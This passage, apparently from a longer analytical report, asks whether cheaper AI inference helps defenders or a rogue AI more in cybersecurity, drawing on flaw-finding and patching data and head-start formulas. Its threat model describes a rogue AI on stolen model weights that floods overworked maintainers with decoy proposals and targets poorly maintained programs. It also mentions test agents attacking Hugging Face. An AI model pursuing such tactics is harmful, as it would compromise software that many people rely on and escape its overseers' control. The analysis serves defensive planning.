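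The notes treat forgery separately. A better classifier helps defenders when they can check directly whether an item is genuine. When they can only judge by appearance, as with a phishing email, the forger can use the same classifier to improve the fake, so more inference on both sides may never favour the defence.

### Has the balance ever shifted?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the balance between attack and defence much because, he argues, it has hardly moved through several technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the world nor been eliminated. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. War deaths per head varied a lot from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.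 Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker also has to defend itself, so a technology that favours attack or defence doesn't favour any particular actor.

A commenter replied with examples of technologies that did shift the balance, such as castles, the cannons that defeated them, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. Deaths are also an odd measure because, as Cullen O'Keefe points out in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024), a strong defence can make wars longer and therefore deadlier. He suggests measuring territory instead, where the trend is clearer, since four states now control about 30% of the world's land and nothing comparable existed 100,000 years ago.

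Another of O'Keefe's objections is that an AI that didn't need breathable air could poison the atmosphere without having to defend itself against the same weapon, so Tabarrok's explanation for the stability might not apply to it. O'Keefe also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. One reader doubted that better weapons were the reason, saying that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly showed up in world figures because it involved only one country.

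O'Keefe points out that a takeover needs only a temporary advantage. A conquered society gets no benefit from the balance returning to normal afterwards. In the 10,000-flaw example, the balance is the same at the beginning and the end, and a graph with one point per decade could miss the attacker's temporary advantage. Long-run stability is therefore weak evidence against a short period of danger, though it is better evidence against the idea that cheaper computing gives attackers a permanent and growing advantage.

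Tabarrok later gave a stronger reason for stability in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*. When oil runs short, high prices lead buyers to find substitutes, which people who predicted disaster forgot. Likewise, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, navies would pay for any defence that cost less than the carriers, so the possible damage is only an upper limit on what the drones cost them. The argument works if an affordable defence exists and the owner has time to buy it. It works less well if the owner of a vulnerable system doesn't bear most of the damage and so has less reason to pay.

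### Which side of the peak software is on

The effect of equal growth in attack and defence probably differs between programs. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 forum post, describes a shift from sparse to dense searching. There were too few human experts to examine more than a small part of the world's code, so attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. AI can search far more of it. The post's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed.

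In the 10,000-flaw example, defenders who have found 70–80% are just past the peak, but a rogue AI with 1% of the effort would still hold more than 30 flaws. To close the window, both sides' efforts would have to grow another four- to fivefold, which would take 1.3 to 1.5 years at f = 3 without new hardware. The 70–80% figure is one person's estimate, and the author acknowledges that others could reasonably expect each new model to find subtler flaws.

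The number of flaws defenders find over time can help show whether the stock of flaws is running out. *The exploitable gap*, a blog post by the security company Radware, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20–30 in a typical earlier month. One month's count isn't enough to tell, but if the stock is finite, such a burst should fade even as models improve. If later models keep finding similar numbers, either the stock is much larger than it looked or new code is refilling it.

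Defenders with weaker models probably haven't reached the peak yet. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models equal budgets to search the core of Windows for bugs. The best model found 116 different bugs, while three open-weight models found 13 to 19 each. An organisation that relied on one of those three would have found at most 16% of the known bugs. In the 10,000-flaw example, both sides' efforts would have to grow more than fivefold from that point to reach the peak, so equal gains would make things worse for some time.

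The same results suggest that finding the first flaw costs very little. The cheapest of the seven, a DeepSeek model, cost about $11 per bug. Not every bug is useful to an attacker, but even a rogue AI with a small budget could afford many such searches.

Statistics on real attacks don't yet show which side is gaining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI had contributed to faster and larger attacks, mostly with existing methods. It did not establish whether the rise in recorded attacks came from AI or from better detection, or whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI.

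Finding flaws is also only part of an attack. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that finding flaws will eventually favour defenders, but that breaking into live networks will favour attackers for much longer. Many small organisations have weak defences and have been fairly safe only because skilled attackers had more valuable targets. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those that attackers were known to exploit, while about 4,000 new flaws received the highest severity rating. The paper suggests that attackers ignored most of the rest mainly because they lacked time, which a rogue AI with enough copies would have.

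## Whether defenders turn more compute into protection in time

Against a harm that takes a fixed amount of work, a larger share of compute gives defenders a head start. Both sides can do that much work eventually, but the larger side gets there first. Suppose defenders have R times the rogue AI's compute, and the work each side can do grows by a factor of f a year. The defenders then reach any given level

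ln R / ln f

years earlier. This formula is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. With 99 times the compute, defenders are 4.2 years ahead at f = 3, 2 years ahead at f = 10 and 1.2 years ahead at f = 50. The ratio is 99 to 1 in all three cases, so faster efficiency gains leave less time to prepare even though nobody's share changes.

How far a rogue AI lags behind the defenders also depends on whether its stock of chips grows. If it kept 1% of a growing world stock, the amount of work it could do would grow about 12-fold a year, on the middle estimate given earlier, and it would be only 1.8 years behind. If it were stuck with the same chips, it would fall further behind over time. For example, if the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year and f is 3, the rogue AI would take 6.4 years longer than the defenders to reach the level they reach two years from now.

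A head start helps only if defenders use it to make the harm harder to cause. In software, they can search a program for flaws, repair them and get users to install the repairs before the rogue AI has enough compute to run the same search. If this takes L years, they finish in time only when f is below R^(1/L). With R = 99, a two-year process is fast enough up to f = 9.9, but a four-year process is fast enough only up to about 3.2.

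### The same argument about training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, made a similar argument about the cost of training models. The cost of training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two results of falling costs. The *access effect* is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys better performance. Both happen at once, so the largest developers don't lose their lead just because their old models become cheap to copy.

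Pilz and colleagues give the example of a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. The developer is the first to train a model with some dangerous capability. By the time the company can afford to train a model with that capability, the developer already has a model with an even more dangerous one. The individual reaches the original capability later still. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the *critical period*. Their model is purely conceptual and gives no estimate of how long this period lasts, but Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, expect it to be short in most cases.

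They want developers to spend this period testing their models and warning governments about what they find. Governments could then restrict physical inputs such as laboratory equipment, and pay developers to build defences that might not otherwise be profitable. In cybersecurity, defenders could use the most advanced models to fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Some capabilities may favour attackers too much for this to work. In the version published in 2025, Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

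In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that people use only AI models they trained themselves. They acknowledge that large developers have actually increased their spending much faster than others and keep some discoveries secret, which lengthens their lead. But if someone steals or publishes an AI model's parameters, the developer's lead in that model's capabilities disappears at once.

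The argument is about training, but the part about timing also applies to inference. When inference needs less compute, a small share of compute can do work that used to take a large one, and a large share can do more than before. Pilz and colleagues say that if models became so good that further improvement hardly mattered, large developers could still defend people by running more copies, or faster ones.

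The order in which actors get new capabilities applies less well to rogue AI. A rogue AI running on stolen frontier model parameters has the newest capabilities from the start and is behind only in how much work it can do. Pilz and colleagues also warn that advanced models may be hard to use for defence if people can't control them.

### Compute owned and compute committed

As in the contests described earlier, R should count only the compute that defenders commit to defence. The head start shrinks quickly when they commit only part of what they own:

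| Share of defenders' compute committed | Head start at f = 3 | At f = 10 | At f = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| A hundredth | None | None | None |

If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with their 20–30% of the world's AI compute, dropped all their other work to defend against a rogue AI with 1%, they would be 2.7 to 3.1 years ahead of it at f = 3.

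Searching for flaws takes far less compute than that. In the Windows tests described earlier, the cheapest model found bugs for about $11 each. By November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which often depends on volunteers. Even if each had cost $1,000 in compute, the total would be $38 million, or 1% of the $3.75 billion that a 1% share of the world's chips would have cost. Defenders could afford to search far more than this, but whether that would protect anyone depends on what they do with the flaws they find.

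Defenders have therefore made some of their largest commitments in people. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into Lightwell, a project that repairs open-source software for companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Lightwell fixed over 400 new flaws in Java libraries between June and October 2026. The project had only just started, but 400 is small next to 37,966.

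### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations that build important software use Claude Mythos Preview before anyone else. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic concluded that progress in software security now depends on how fast people can verify, report and repair flaws, because finding them has become much easier.

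Anthropic also used its models on more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results. The table compares the count from May, which Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted to a security mailing list, with the one that Anthropic (2026) gave in November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
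| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number waiting for a patch tripled, even though the patched share of reported flaws doubled from 6% to 12%. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. That is nearly all of the 4.2-year head start that defenders get from a 99-to-1 advantage at f = 3.

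The real backlog may be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Other reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before the details become public. Anthropic also said in May that it was probably missing patches that maintainers had released unannounced. But a flaw counts as patched once a fix exists, even if few users have installed it. Most of the 37,966 candidates aren't in the backlog, because nobody has reported them yet. Anthropic describes human review as "the rate limiting step".

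*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, gives a much worse assessment. It uses Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws, which marked only 217 as fixed in November. Between September and November, the ledger gained just 15 fixes while the models found 11,813 more candidates. Anthropic's headline count rose by 208 patches over the same period, from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported for September. The ledger gets only occasional bulk updates, which may explain part of the difference. The security expert Bruce Schneier also found the data hard to make sense of, and complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. By either count, fewer than 2% of the candidates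 had a known fix.

Many of the unfixed flaws may not matter much. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. These figures are reassuring about the human attackers of 2026, but less so about a rogue AI with enough copies to try flaws that others ignore.

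Other people are finding the same flaws. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. A duplicate is good news when the other finder is a maintainer, since the flaw may already be fixed. But a rogue AI could probably also find flaws that several people can find independently, and it has more time to do so each week they stay in the queue.

### Why repairs take longer

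An individual repair can be quick. In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But that average excludes unpatched flaws, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by then. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

There are often very few people to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Running a thousand more copies of a model would add to the reports these maintainers have to read without giving them more time.

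The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, found that such reports can take a lot of work. In November they received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanning service in a single email. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were real vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong and recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The team had to assess all 45, and when Stenberg wrote about it, 11 of the 41 real problems were still unfixed. Some reports came with almost exactly the right patch, but most fixes took human effort.

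Even after someone writes a fix, users may remain unprotected. An engineer at Amazon's cloud business told Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, that getting a project to accept a tested fix is the tricky part, because open source has always depended on trust between people. Projects may also repair the latest version of their code but leave the flaw in the versions people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, says these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find. Both defenders and attackers can look for them, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

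The same thing happens in software development generally. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers had risen to 2.09 times the baseline. If reviewers could only just keep up before and don't get faster, more than half of those proposals join a growing queue. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%.

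If 2.8 times as much coding leads to 1.3 times as many releases, releases grow roughly with the fourth root of coding activity. A tenfold increase in coding would then lead to only about 1.8 times as many releases. This is a crude extrapolation, since the 180% increase in coding was the largest effect and the study wasn't about security fixes. A tenfold increase in compute might also increase coding by much less than tenfold.

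### Defenders who can move faster

Companies patch flaws in their own code much faster than open-source volunteers do. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source projects. The customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies not having to coordinate with volunteers.

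Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, also shows that a well-staffed defender can fix many more flaws when AI finds many more. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks in early 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. When Mozilla tested Mythos Preview soon afterwards, it found 271 flaws, more than ten times as many, and fixed them all in one version of the browser.

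Even smaller projects can release fixes sooner when they have a good reason. The curl team brought its October release forward by a few weeks after someone reported a serious flaw. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the release would also fix 21 less serious ones.

Automated patching could remove more of the bottleneck. OpenAI's Codex Security, part of its Daybreak cybersecurity programme, scanned more than 30 million code changes in 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that the system automatically determined that over 500,000 findings had been fixed. This number isn't comparable to the 629 known patches from Anthropic's open-source work, because an automatic check that a finding has gone away doesn't show that AI wrote the fix or that the flaw was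 serious. The article also doesn't give the number of findings still unfixed.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project for open-source software that still relies on people. Security engineers help with the patches and review the AI's findings before maintainers see them. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part by June. This saves maintainers time, but the number of projects it can cover depends on how many engineers are available. An AI reviewer would be easier to scale up, provided that maintainers could trust it not to approve a bad patch like the one curl received.

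### Early access to the strongest models

Developers can also give defenders a head start, regardless of anyone's share of compute, by letting them use a new model first. Anthropic said it didn't release Mythos Preview to the public in spring 2026 because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. OpenAI offers more capable and permissive security tools to defenders whose identity it has verified.

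This kind of head start probably lasts 4 to 7 months, the lag that AISI found between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. At 23 patches a week, open-source maintainers would fix about 400 to 700 flaws in that time, compared with the 4,458 that were waiting in November. Customers of Anthropic's security tool would fix 12,000 to 21,000 if they kept up their early pace. The head start could therefore be plenty of time for those customers but far too little for open-source maintainers.

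Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, keeping it from the public hardly delayed attackers, who could have used other models. The rediscovery tests in the previous section suggest that Mythos did have some advantage, though other models sometimes found the same flaws.

Restricting access to a model also gives no protection if that model itself goes rogue. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in its own tests, so the attack didn't depend on a public release.

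### Protection that takes no compute

Some defences work no matter how many copies of an AI are running. In a set of 122 test runs that AISI reported in August 2026, a human maintainer refused the malicious code without needing any chips. Ten times as many copies could send ten times as many proposals, but a maintainer who accepts code only from people they know can turn them all down for the same reason.

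Anthropic recommends other measures that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs. These can stop an attack at a later step even when the attacker exploits a flaw that nobody else knows about. They help most where patches are slow, because an organisation can adopt them without waiting for a maintainer.

But the people who would have to refuse malicious code often also have hundreds of AI-written reports to read, and a tired maintainer might let through something they would normally catch. A rogue AI could make this more likely by sending many harmless proposals, which would cost less to write if inference were cheaper. Defenders could use AI to filter what reaches the maintainer, so more compute on their side would help here after all.

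### The threshold elasticity of software

This suggests that the threshold elasticity ε differs widely between programs. It is close to 0 for a program that nobody maintains, because the flaws defenders find are never repaired. For a program like Firefox, with paid staff and users who install updates quickly, extra searching soon removes flaws that an attacker could have used. For such programs, ε could reach 1 or more, especially once defenders have found most of the flaws.

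Between these extremes, the figures from Demirer and colleagues suggest a value of about 0.25. That assumes defenders' coding grows in proportion to their compute, and that the work an attacker must do grows in proportion to the number of releases. Both assumptions favor the defenders, so 0.25 may be too high for projects that rely on volunteers.

Even such a low value can matter a great deal. Take a rogue AI on fixed chips that can do a hundredth of the work needed for a harm, with f = 3. The formulas for crossing times given earlier produce these waits:

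| ε | Defenders gain only from efficiency | Defenders' hardware also grows 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.25 | 5.6 years | 8.8 years |
| 0.5 | 8.4 years | Never |

In the right-hand column, the rogue AI never reaches the threshold if ε is above 0.48. Defenders can therefore keep a harm out of the AI's reach without turning all of their extra compute into protection. But they have to keep committing the same fraction of their compute as it grows, and they need enough people to turn the results into repairs.

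The table also treats defenders' responses as immediate. While a flaw is waiting for review or its patch is waiting to be installed, defenders' extra compute doesn't make the flaw harder to exploit, so ε is effectively 0 for an attack during that time. A rogue AI that can attack within days would face software that lacks the fixes from the latest search for flaws.

A rogue AI would also choose its targets. If a harm requires breaking into one particular well-maintained program, the relevant ε is that program's. But when the AI could cause the harm through any of a thousand programs, it can pick one with a single overworked maintainer, and the compute defenders use to protect Firefox won't stop it.
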